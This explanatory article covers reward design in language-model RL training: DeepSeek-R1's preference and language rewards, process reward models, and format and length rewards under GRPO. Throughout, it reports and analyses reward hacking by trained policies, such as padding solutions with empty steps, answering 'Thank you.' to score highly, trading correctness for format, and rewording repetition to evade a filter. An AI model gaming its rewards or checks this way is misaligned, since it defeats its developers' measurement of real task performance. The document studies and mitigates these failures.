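Each response is presumably scored only on the reward terms that apply to its prompt, since a mathematics problem has no helpfulness score and a request for a poem has no correct answer. In that case, helpfulness never competes with correctness within a GRPO group, unlike style in the earlier example. The two rewards compete through the model's shared parameters instead, because every update on general prompts also affects how the model solves programming problems. The effective weight of the preference reward then depends largely on how many updates use it.

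### How DeepSeek built the preference reward

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions, judged by its earlier model V3. It prompted V3 to write its own answer first, compare both responses with it and correct any mistakes. V3 was then to consider whether the responses were helpful, relevant and concise, and choose one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one response to "significantly better" for the other. DeepSeek collected four verdicts on each pair, randomized which response appeared first, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the dataset to make the reward model less likely to favor long answers.

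The filter removes noisy labels, but also pairs of similar quality. *DeepSeek-R1* does not specify how it converts verdicts to numbers. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "significantly better" as 2, four verdicts of "slightly better" average exactly 1, and the filter drops the pair. The reward model's training data would then contain few of the small differences between strong responses that Zhang and colleagues used to refine their rubrics.

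The reward model can also inherit V3's mistakes. RewardBench tests judges on comparisons where the better response is known. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that V3 averaged 87.0% on this benchmark but only 79.8% on the difficult chat comparisons. Taking the majority of six votes raised the scores to 89.6% and 82.6%. Averaging four verdicts should likewise have removed some random errors from R1's preference data, but it cannot remove a bias that affects every verdict.

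DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the corresponding model scores its responses. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, which limits its interference with the reasoning, while the safety model scores the reasoning as well.

### Why DeepSeek limited it to 400 steps

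The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek introduced general prompts and preference rewards only in the final 400. DeepSeek warns that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. Each step in the first reinforcement learning stage used 32 questions. If the last stage did the same, its final 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, less than a fifth of the 66,000 helpfulness questions in the training data.

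The KL penalty offered little protection over a long run. In the first stage, its coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The last stage kept most of these settings. Each replacement resets the penalty to zero, so the penalty does not limit how far the policy can eventually move from its starting point. Capping the number of training steps limits that distance indirectly. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping early, so DeepSeek may have lost little by relying on a step limit.

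Limiting the preference phase to 400 steps requires no new labels and no second reward model. However, it doesn't correct the reward's errors, and the policy can start learning them from the first step. The safe number of steps also depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the reward model, so other developers cannot just copy DeepSeek's limit. They need a measure other than the learned reward to decide when to stop. DeepSeek reports no comparison of shorter and longer preference phases, so it is unclear how close 400 is to the best choice.

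### Rising reward and falling programming scores

DeepSeek's evidence of reward hacking is a plot in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*. Over about 700 steps of training with the helpfulness reward model, the reward rises while performance falls on Codeforces, a competitive programming site whose problems have automatic tests. The plot's axis for the share of problems solved on the first attempt runs from 28% to 36%, so the fall is at most about eight percentage points. DeepSeek's explanation is that a policy can learn to exploit systematic biases or inaccuracies in the reward model, which may harm complex reasoning.

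The plot resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but their gold and proxy models scored the same responses. Here, the helpfulness reward model was trained only on non-reasoning questions, while Codeforces tests programming. Training on general questions could make the model worse at programming even if the helpfulness reward were perfect, because it uses the same parameters for both.

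DeepSeek could have distinguished between these explanations by asking people whether the general answers also became less helpful during the run, but it reports no such test. Stopping early makes sense under either explanation, but the long-term remedies differ. DeepSeek needed a better reward model if the policy was exploiting the existing one, while more programming problems in the mix might have been enough if the policy was forgetting how to program.

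### Gains during the final stage

The complete last stage, including its short preference phase, improved most of the scores DeepSeek reports. The largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with another model's.

| Benchmark | Before the last stage | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended questions) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
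| ArenaHard (open-ended questions) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| C-SimpleQA (factual questions in Chinese) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

These results do not show how much the preference reward contributed. The stage combined reasoning problems, general instructions, safety prompts and several rewards, and it added the general prompts and the preference rewards at the same time. *DeepSeek-R1* includes no scores from step 1,300, just before that change, and no run without it. Without those comparisons, the higher Codeforces rating does not show that the preference reward was harmless, because the first 1,300 steps could have raised the rating by more than the last 400 lowered it.

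ArenaHard is also not a fully independent test of the reward. DeepSeek took the format of V3's judging instructions from ArenaHard, and the benchmark's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, received only the final summary, as the helpfulness model did. A policy that learned to exploit V3's biases could therefore score well on ArenaHard if GPT-4 Turbo shares them.

Human votes provide a better check on the finished model. On Chatbot Arena, users choose between responses from two anonymous models. A week after its release, R1 shared first place in a version of the site's ranking that adjusts for style, including length and formatting. DeepSeek gives no such ranking for the model before its last stage, so it is unclear from the votes what that stage added.

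### The language consistency reward

R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese led DeepSeek to add a reward based on a simple count of the words in the model's reasoning:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

If 50 of 1,000 words are in another language, the language reward is 0.95. DeepSeek added this reward directly to the others for both reasoning and general prompts. Because it cannot exceed 1, it cannot make a wrong answer earn more than a correct one when both follow the required format. Before the format reward, a correct answer with a language reward of 0.9 earns 1.9, while a wrong answer entirely in the target language earns 1.

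When every answer in a group is correct, as happens on problems the policy already solves reliably, tiny differences in the language reward can determine the update. Suppose four correct answers have language scores of 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.98. Their mean is 0.99 and their standard deviation is 0.01, so GRPO gives the first two an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Two correct and two wrong answers would receive the same advantages.

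DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's initial fine-tuning examples, which also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward but remained stable throughout training with it. Mathematics performance was about the same in both runs, while programming performance was slightly worse with the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* does not explain why the two subjects differed. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable reasoning.

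The comparison is useful evidence about an auxiliary reward because it changes one term and measures both the benefit and the harm. But the tested model was nearly a hundred times smaller than the 671-billion-parameter R1, so the harm to R1 may have been different. DeepSeek reports no tests of other weights for either the language reward or the preference reward. A smaller weight on the language reward might have kept the language just as consistent without harming programming.

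DeepSeek could use the language reward in both reinforcement learning stages because a word count is harder to exploit than a learned score. Unlike a learned score, the count measures the same thing however much the policy changes, and the reward cannot rise further once a response is entirely in the target language. But the count covers only one aspect of readability, since it does not check whether the words make sense. All of R1's reinforcement learning questions were in Chinese or English, and DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 may reason and respond in English when a user writes in another language.

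### How DeepSeek's later models use learned judgments

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek took a precaution against reward hacking before R1 by including both the score and the reasoning behind it in the preference data for V3's reward model. DeepSeek's later models rely more heavily on judges that write out their reasoning.

For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek scored general tasks with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its evaluation, and gave each prompt its own rubric. For reasoning and for agent tasks, in which a model uses tools, DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards and the language consistency reward and added a length penalty (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). It trained reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together in a single reinforcement learning stage, partly to prevent the model from forgetting earlier skills. Training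 on general tasks was therefore no longer limited to a short phase at the end.

V3.2's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the example of four correct answers, the advantages would shrink from ±1 to ±0.01, so small differences in language would have much less effect. Skipping the division also makes the scale of each reward matter more. Multiplying all the rewards for one kind of task by 10 would make the advantages for that task ten times as large.

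For V3.2, DeepSeek excluded very unlikely tokens when sampling responses and applied the same exclusions during training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that this combination preserved language consistency, so the model did not depend on the language reward alone.

For V4, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output only a number. On tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both its judging and its answering. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek claims that this makes scoring highly robust and requires few human annotations, but the paper's description of the method doesn't compare it with an ordinary reward model.

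A judge that changes with the policy may avoid one weakness of R1's helpfulness model, which stayed fixed while the policy's responses changed. But when the same model writes and scores a response, a single blind spot can affect both the response and its score. The rubrics can also be incomplete, as in the medical training run.

DeepSeek also replaced V3.2's combined reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own responses and learns to match how specialist models would continue them. DeepSeek no longer trains the final model on a single sum of rewards like R1's. But the specialists still go through reinforcement learning with rewards for their own fields, so errors in those rewards can reach the final model through them.

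## Step-by-step rewards in mathematics training

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in R1's reasoning training, but other researchers have tried to train language models on mathematics with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In several experiments, the policy learned to get high step scores without doing any mathematics. The method of combining the step scores during training mattered at least as much as their coefficient.

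### Why developers want to score steps

A correct-or-not reward gives one number for a whole solution. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 7, training makes all ten steps less likely, including the six correct ones. Pan and colleagues attribute this difficulty, known as the credit assignment problem, to the sparsity of the reward. When every sampled solution to a problem is wrong, GRPO learns nothing from the correctness reward. Step scores could show where a solution failed and distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one.

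Process reward models also work well for choosing among finished solutions. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained one on human judgments of individual steps and tested it on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 42.4% of the problems with a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from 1,024 attempts raised this to 57.4%, and choosing the attempt with the best process score instead raised it to 62.6%. This result makes the process score seem suitable as a training reward.

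The usual way to train on step scores is to add them up. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, write the objective as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k+\text{Correct}(q,s)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(s \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid q)}\Big]$$

where $s$ is a solution to question $q$ with $K$ steps, and $r_k$ is the process reward model's score for step $k$, which cannot exceed 1. The second term, which they call the success reward, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the step scores, and the last term is the KL penalty.

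### How empty steps earned a high reward

Gao, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. In separate runs, they added a learned reward to the success reward, either from an outcome reward model, which estimates whether the finished answer is correct, or from a process reward model.

| Rewards used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90% |
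| Success reward | 30.58% |
| Success reward and outcome model | 30.57% |
| Success reward and process model | 11.16% |

The outcome model probably made no difference because it only estimated what the success reward already measured exactly. Training with the process model left the policy much worse than before. The 11.16% figure is from the end of the first pass through the data, and accuracy fell further after that.

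Solutions had become much longer, with many more steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues published an example in which the task is to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The solution begins with "Understand pattern." and "Find known numbers.", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps are as short as "Step nothing.", which still scored 0.13, or an emoji. The whole solution earned a return of 146.42. A correct answer is worth 1 in the objective above, and 5 with the weights listed for the training runs, so almost all of the return came from step scores. Since no step can score above 1, the solution must have had at least 142 steps.

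Such vague steps may have scored so well because of how the researchers labeled them. They had another model try eight times to finish the solution from each step, and labeled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A step that only announces a plan leaves the problem as solvable as before, so it can easily be labeled correct.

A smaller coefficient $\alpha$ would not have removed the incentive to add filler steps. Each filler step with score $r$ adds $\alpha r$ to the return, so more than $1/(\alpha r)$ of them add more to the return than a correct answer worth 1.

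| Coefficient $\alpha$ | Steps needed at a score of 0.9 | Steps needed at a score of 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 112 | 770 |

A coefficient of 0.01 is less cautious than it looks, because at eight tokens a step, a policy can write 112 vague steps in only about 900 tokens. A small enough coefficient can limit the effect of a bounded reward that scores each answer once, such as a format bonus. But when a reward is summed over steps, its effective weight grows with the length of the solution, which the policy controls.

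The maximum response length and the KL penalty still limit the sum of step rewards. The KL penalty can also grow with every step, but only to the extent that the policy makes the step more likely than the reference model does. After a hundred filler steps, the reference model may well predict another, so adding one may increase the penalty very little.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) calls the same behavior "farming", where policies repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. Its reward function subtracts 0.3 for any solution that loops without reaching the exact answer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that giving a bonus only once prevents it from accumulating, but that even a single bonus can change which solution training favors.

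### Limiting the total with Clip and Delta

Averaging the step scores would keep the total below 1, and subtracting a fixed amount per step would discourage padding. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested both rules on correct solutions they had padded by hand. With enough copies of the final sentence, the padded solution outscored the original under either rule. Averaging fails because repeating a step that scores above the average raises the average. For example, steps scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 average 0.80, and repeating the last one ten more times raises the average to 0.88. The researchers also tried normalizing the step scores as DeepSeekMath does, and accuracy fell from 29.66% after two passes through the data to 12.36% after five.

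They proposed two other remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from every score and sets any positive result to zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, Clip converts step scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5 into rewards of 0, 0 and −0.4. No step receives a positive reward, so extra steps cannot raise the total step reward above zero. However, Clip sets no lower limit on that total. A correct solution with ten steps scored 0.3 would lose 6 points, more than the 5 it gains for being correct, so a process model that underrates long but valid reasoning could push the policy toward short answers.

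Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's:

$$r_k^{\text{delta}}=\begin{cases} r_k-r_{k+1} & \text{if } k<K-1\\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k=K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k=K\end{cases}$$

The last step gets nothing because the success reward already covers it. When these rewards are added up, every score except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

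$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\dots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1}=r_1$$

Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and a final step gives the answer. Delta assigns the four steps rewards of 0.2, −0.1, 0.8 and 0, which total 0.9. Inserting a hundred filler steps before the answer leaves the total at 0.9.

Delta still leaves a small incentive to pad solutions. Training credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Under Delta, this sum is $\alpha r_k$ plus the success reward for every step before the last, and only the success reward for the last step. A filler step that postpones a correct answer can therefore earn slightly more credit than giving the answer immediately. Applying Clip before Delta removes this advantage because a clipped score is never positive.

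Combining Clip and Delta gave the best accuracy in the original test, 31.44%, against 30.30% for Clip alone, 30.68% for Delta alone and 30.58% for the success reward. Gao, Xu and colleagues then tested the combination on six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. When the models always chose the likeliest token, it raised accuracy on MATH over the success reward alone by less than one point for five models and lowered it by 0.4 points for the sixth. When the models sampled their answers, all six gained, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The remedies clearly prevented the collapse, but the evidence that process scores then improved accuracy is weaker, because the gains are small and the paper does not measure how much results vary between training runs.

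### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping, a method from older theory for adding rewards safely, relies on a similar cancellation. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied why extra rewards for progress sometimes teach the wrong behavior. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a program for steering a bicycle toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on every lap.

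Their solution starts with a potential $\Phi(s)$, which assigns a number to each state. In mathematics training, a state is the question and the steps written so far. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns the added reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate at which training discounts later rewards. Riding away from the goal now costs as much as riding toward it gains, so a full circle earns nothing when $\gamma$ is 1. Over a whole solution with $\gamma=1$, the added rewards sum to $\Phi(s_K)-\Phi(s_0)$, the final potential minus the initial one.

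For tasks that end, the added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged if the potential is zero in every final state, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states. The added rewards then sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the question but not on the solution. The guarantee holds even if the potential is badly wrong. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the task.

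Delta comes close to this form. If $\Phi$ is the negative of the step score, Delta's terms are exactly the shaping rewards from the first step onward, with a final potential of zero. But Delta omits the shaping reward for reaching the first step, which would have cancelled $r_1$. It also gives each difference one step early, so the credit for a step depends on that step's own score. This is the only way the process model influences training, but it also means that the guarantee no longer applies. Delta has a bound instead. With weights of 1 and 5, a wrong solution receives at most 1 and a correct one at least 5, so the step scores can change the ranking only among correct solutions or among wrong ones.

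Even when the intermediate scores cancel, the rewards can favor one response over another if the final potential can vary. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the differences in potential add up to a bonus for the finished response, and this bonus can differ between responses.

The theorem also has limited use for GRPO, where shaping can help only when training credits steps separately. If every solution to a question gets the same added total, subtracting the group average removes it and leaves whole-solution advantages unchanged. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, adds a shaping-style reward under GRPO's normalization. It uses the theorem to argue that the design is sound but doesn't claim the full guarantee. Robotics offers some evidence of a practical benefit. On a simulated humanoid, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that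 potential-based terms barely sped up learning but were much less sensitive to scaling than ordinary shaping rewards.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues blamed the failure of process rewards on the summation itself. When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step, because one mistake is enough to ruin a proof. Training on the sum optimizes something else. Their method, PURE, trains on the lowest score as well. In practice, it replaces each step score with

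$$r_k^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_k$$

and leaves the rest of the training code unchanged. At $T=0.1$, the value they used, steps scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002. The total is about 0.2, the score of the worst step, and adding more good steps barely changes it.

The researchers trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed step scores, training collapsed at step 25, even when they also gave a correctness reward on a tenth of the problems. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5 before training to about 30 by step 80. Training with worst-step scoring stayed stable for more than 200 steps, but with process rewards alone, reward hacking still appeared at step 270.

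Cheng and colleagues observed three kinds of hacking, each with a different cause:

- **Thinking without solving.** The policy outlined an approach and never carried it out. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven headed steps such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value" and computed nothing. Summation encouraged this because planning steps scored higher than attempts at a solution.
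- **One enormous step.** The reward code treated a blank line as the end of a step, and the policy stopped writing blank lines. An alternative way of calculating the baseline caused this by penalizing solutions with more steps.
- **No steps at all.** The policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. A process model reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing what follows, so it gave these replies high scores. Cheng and colleagues consider this outcome inevitable when a process reward model of the current kind is the only reward.

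Their best model combined worst-step scores on all problems with a correctness reward on a random 10% of them. It scored 82.5% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, and averaged 53.3% over the five benchmarks. Process rewards alone averaged 49.3%, and correctness rewards on every problem averaged 48.3%. The combination beat the correctness reward by 5 points on average, and 4.5 of those points came from solving nine more AMC23 problems. It also had the best average for the other two models, by 2 to 3 points, so the advantage does not come from AMC23 alone. Cheng and colleagues chose the best saved checkpoint for every method, which raises all the scores. The combination also needs more labels than the 10% figure suggests, because people had labeled the steps used to train the process model.

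### The collapse at step 365

In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards and kept the correctness reward on a tenth of the problems. Accuracy and rewards fell sharply at step 365, but they do not attribute the collapse to the doubling.

They attribute the collapse to long, repetitive answers that the answer checker marked as correct. Until step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, and training remained stable. At step 361, some of the answers marked correct also became highly repetitive or reached the length limit. The checker checked only the final answer, so these solutions received the full reward for correctness, and training collapsed within five updates.

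The timing fits this explanation, but Cheng and colleagues' attempt to confirm it failed. They gave repetitive answers no reward even when the checker accepted them, and training still collapsed. They say the policy switched to repeating itself in different words, which their repetition measure could not detect. They did not report a matched run without the doubling, so the larger weight may or may not have contributed. The process model did not penalize the repetition because its training data contained no such patterns.

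### Process rewards in 2026

Recent experiments confirm that process scores are a poor sole reward, even when the total is capped. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on AIME competition problems. One run used the process score of the last step as its only reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Having another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so about 43% of the gain from training came from wording.

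A second run used a different process model and scored each solution by its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and stopped. Like the empty replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this sentence contains no error for the process model to detect. The difficulty of AIME problems for a model this small partly explains the low accuracy, but not the high scores for empty answers. Tiwari and colleagues report no run with a correctness reward for comparison.

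Process scores have been more useful when training makes them subordinate to correctness. *H$^2$R* (2026) gives no reward for a wrong answer, however good its reasoning looks. Without this rule, 34.2% of wrong answers received high process scores, and accuracy fell from 45.65% to 39.13%. These accuracies match 21 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so if the test had 46 problems, the rule gained three. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, *PRIME* (2026) judges the consistency of the reasoning as well as the final answer. This raised average accuracy from 37.12% to 41.70% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.15% to 47.07% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

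Withholding all reward from wrong answers discards information about which of them came close. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) keeps that information by subtracting the average process score of a group's wrong answers from each wrong answer's score. In the paper's example, a fluent but wrong solution scored 0.736 and the wrong answers averaged 0.643, so its bonus was only 0.093. Correct answers kept their full scores, which also widened the gap between right and wrong. Over ten random seeds, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 74.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 69.7% for training on correctness alone with twice as many samples per problem.

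The strongest evidence for using process rewards alone comes from a study without a learned reward model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems and compared its calculations with those in a reference solution. The reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference. Training with this process reward alone produced 63.73% accuracy, compared with 53.75% for a correctness reward. Since the last calculation in a reference solution normally gives the answer, the process reward also favored correct answers.

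The model's reasoning still got worse in other ways. On a sample of 45 questions, GPT-4o's error analysis often found contradictions in the process-trained model's solutions. Only 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% with the correctness reward and 56% before training. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that process rewards made the steps more valid.

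Palandye and colleagues also varied the balance between the two rewards. Accuracy was 61.10% with a process weight of 0.9, 57.40% with 0.5 and 49.30% with 0.1. The last figure is lower than the 53.75% reached with no process reward. They suggest that the two signals conflicted at the 0.1 weight. Each setting has only one accuracy figure, so the dip could partly reflect variation between training runs, but it does not support the idea that a small weight is automatically safe.

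## Format and length rewards that outweigh correctness

Summed step scores overwhelmed correctness because the policy could keep adding steps. Format and length rewards usually have a fixed maximum, so they cannot grow this way, but they can still displace correctness within a few dozen training steps. Researchers have found that giving them less weight often fails to prevent this.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy

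Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on 10,000 mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards. A response earned 1 point for a correct final answer, 1 point for placing its reasoning and its answer inside designated tags, and 1 point for staying within 2,800 tokens. Beyond that length, the third reward fell gradually to zero at 3,000 tokens, where generation stopped.

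Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together (the total minus accuracy) rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The policy had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers. Each such answer earned 2 points, the same as a correct answer of acceptable length in the wrong format.

A short, correct and well-formatted answer still earned the most, 3 points, but the policy could produce one only when it solved the problem. It could produce a wrong answer worth 2 points almost every time. At step 35 its responses averaged 1.445 points, so switching to the 2-point answer without trying to solve the problem immediately raised its reward.

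The length reward was the same for a 20-token answer as for a 2,000-token one, so it did not directly favor very short answers. Responses probably became shorter because a quick guess avoids the risk of being cut off at 3,000 tokens, which leaves the answer's tags unclosed and loses both the format reward and the length reward.

Training with equally weighted rewards lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%, while raising its format score from 25.6% to 94.4%. The same rewards raised the accuracy of a much weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, from 8.5% to 15.9%.

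Yuan and colleagues saw a similar imbalance when they rewarded correct answers and accurate citations equally. In one example, the retrieved passages contained the answer, "Rob Davies", but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry that left out the name. They call the problem aggregation-induced reward hacking because each reward measures something useful and the failure comes from adding them together.

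### How GRPO cancels a weight

Suppose a policy gives eight wrong answers to a problem, two of them in the right format, and the format reward has weight $w$. The two formatted answers earn $w$ and the others earn 0, so the mean reward is $0.25w$ and the standard deviation is $0.433w$. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which cancels $w$. The formatted answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58, whether the weight is 1 or 0.01.

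The cancellation is approximate because implementers add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this rarely matters. With a constant of 0.0001, a weight of 0.1 still gives the formatted answers an advantage of +1.73, and even a weight of 0.001 gives them +1.41.

Now replace one of the unformatted wrong answers with a correct answer that is also unformatted. The weight then makes a large difference.

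| Response | No correct answer, any weight | One correct answer, weight 0.1 | One correct answer, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, formatted | +1.73 | −0.15 | +1.29 |
| Wrong, unformatted | −0.58 | −0.46 | −0.77 |
| Correct, unformatted | – | +2.62 | +1.29 |

In this second group, the update favors formatted wrong answers only if the weight exceeds one sixth. A low weight therefore protects correctness on problems the policy sometimes solves, but does nothing on problems where all eight attempts fail.

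When all eight attempts at a problem fail, only format and length affect the update, and this happens more often as accuracy falls. If all problems were equally hard, a policy with an accuracy of 0.258 would fail all eight attempts on 9% of them. At an accuracy of 0.090, it would do so on 47%. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes both figures higher.

### Whether a lower weight is enough

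*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple mathematical model in which a policy can pursue either an easy auxiliary reward, which it always earns, or the main task, which it completes with probability $\rho$. In the simplest version, no response earns both rewards. If the two rewards have equal weights, pursuing the auxiliary reward earns more on average whenever $\rho$ is below 1, even if the policy could solve 90% of the problems.

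Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges on the easy strategy from any starting point, if each update equals its average over all possible groups. The result also holds when some responses earn both rewards. For this model only, it makes precise the rule of thumb from Lambert's course that reinforcement learning optimizes whichever objective is easiest to improve.

With unequal weights, the main task has the higher average reward when the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the main weight is below $\rho$. This limit is exact for Dr.GRPO, a variant that, like DeepSeek-V3.2's, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For ordinary GRPO, Li and colleagues calculated the highest safe ratio numerically, using groups of eight.

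| Chance of completing the main task | Dr.GRPO | GRPO, starting with 85% of responses on the main task | GRPO, starting with 60% on the easy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | None found down to 0.001 |

In GRPO, a single auxiliary weight has to work for both easy and hard problems. On easy problems, the weight can be higher than one would expect from the average reward. On hard problems, any weight above zero may be too high, because most groups contain no success on the main task.

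Li and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 models on difficult mathematics problems. In some runs they added a reward for responses under 200 tokens. In others they added a deliberately flawed reward for any negative final answer, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5% of the problems. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

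| Rewards | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for the auxiliary reward | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |

With equal weights and the brevity reward, both models' responses shrank to about nine tokens, just enough for a guess. Reducing the auxiliary weight to 0.1 prevented the collapse in only one of the four cases. On the smaller model with the negative-answer reward, Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the takeover, but at every weight almost all final answers eventually became negative. They conclude that reweighting affects only when the auxiliary reward takes over. The larger model's 61.6% is an exception, at least over the 500 steps of training.

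These were severe tests. The 4-billion-parameter model's responses averaged 497 tokens before training, and the limit was 512, so many were probably cut off before they reached an answer. GRPO is most likely to cancel a low weight when correct answers are rare, as they were at the start of training.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, tested a more useful length limit, 4,000 tokens, on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They write that a model often maximizes a much easier reward "regardless of the assigned weights". Under GRPO, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to AIME problems by less than half a percentage point, but cutting it to 0.25 clearly raised the share.

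Yuan and colleagues also found that giving accuracy twice the weight of either format or length reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it. With these weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy after training was 45.9%, which was higher than the 37.5% with equal weights but still 10 points lower than before training.

Results with other algorithms suggest that group normalization caused much of the harm. PPO, which does not compare responses within a group, reached 54.3% accuracy with the same three equally weighted rewards. But the PPO policy also learned the format less well, scoring 53.5% on it, so slower learning may explain part of the difference. Each figure comes from a single run.

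Normalization cannot be the only cause, because Dr.GRPO also collapsed when Li and colleagues weighted the rewards equally. With the brevity reward, the models solved only 17.4% and 21.2% of the problems. In their theory, a low enough weight would protect Dr.GRPO on problems the policy can sometimes solve, but in their main experiments they tested Dr.GRPO only with equal weights.

The same auxiliary reward weight may also suit some tasks and not others. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing, with auxiliary rewards for length and, in writing, a reward model's score. For Qwen3-4B-Base, removing these auxiliary rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. Halving their weights raised the mathematics score by far less.

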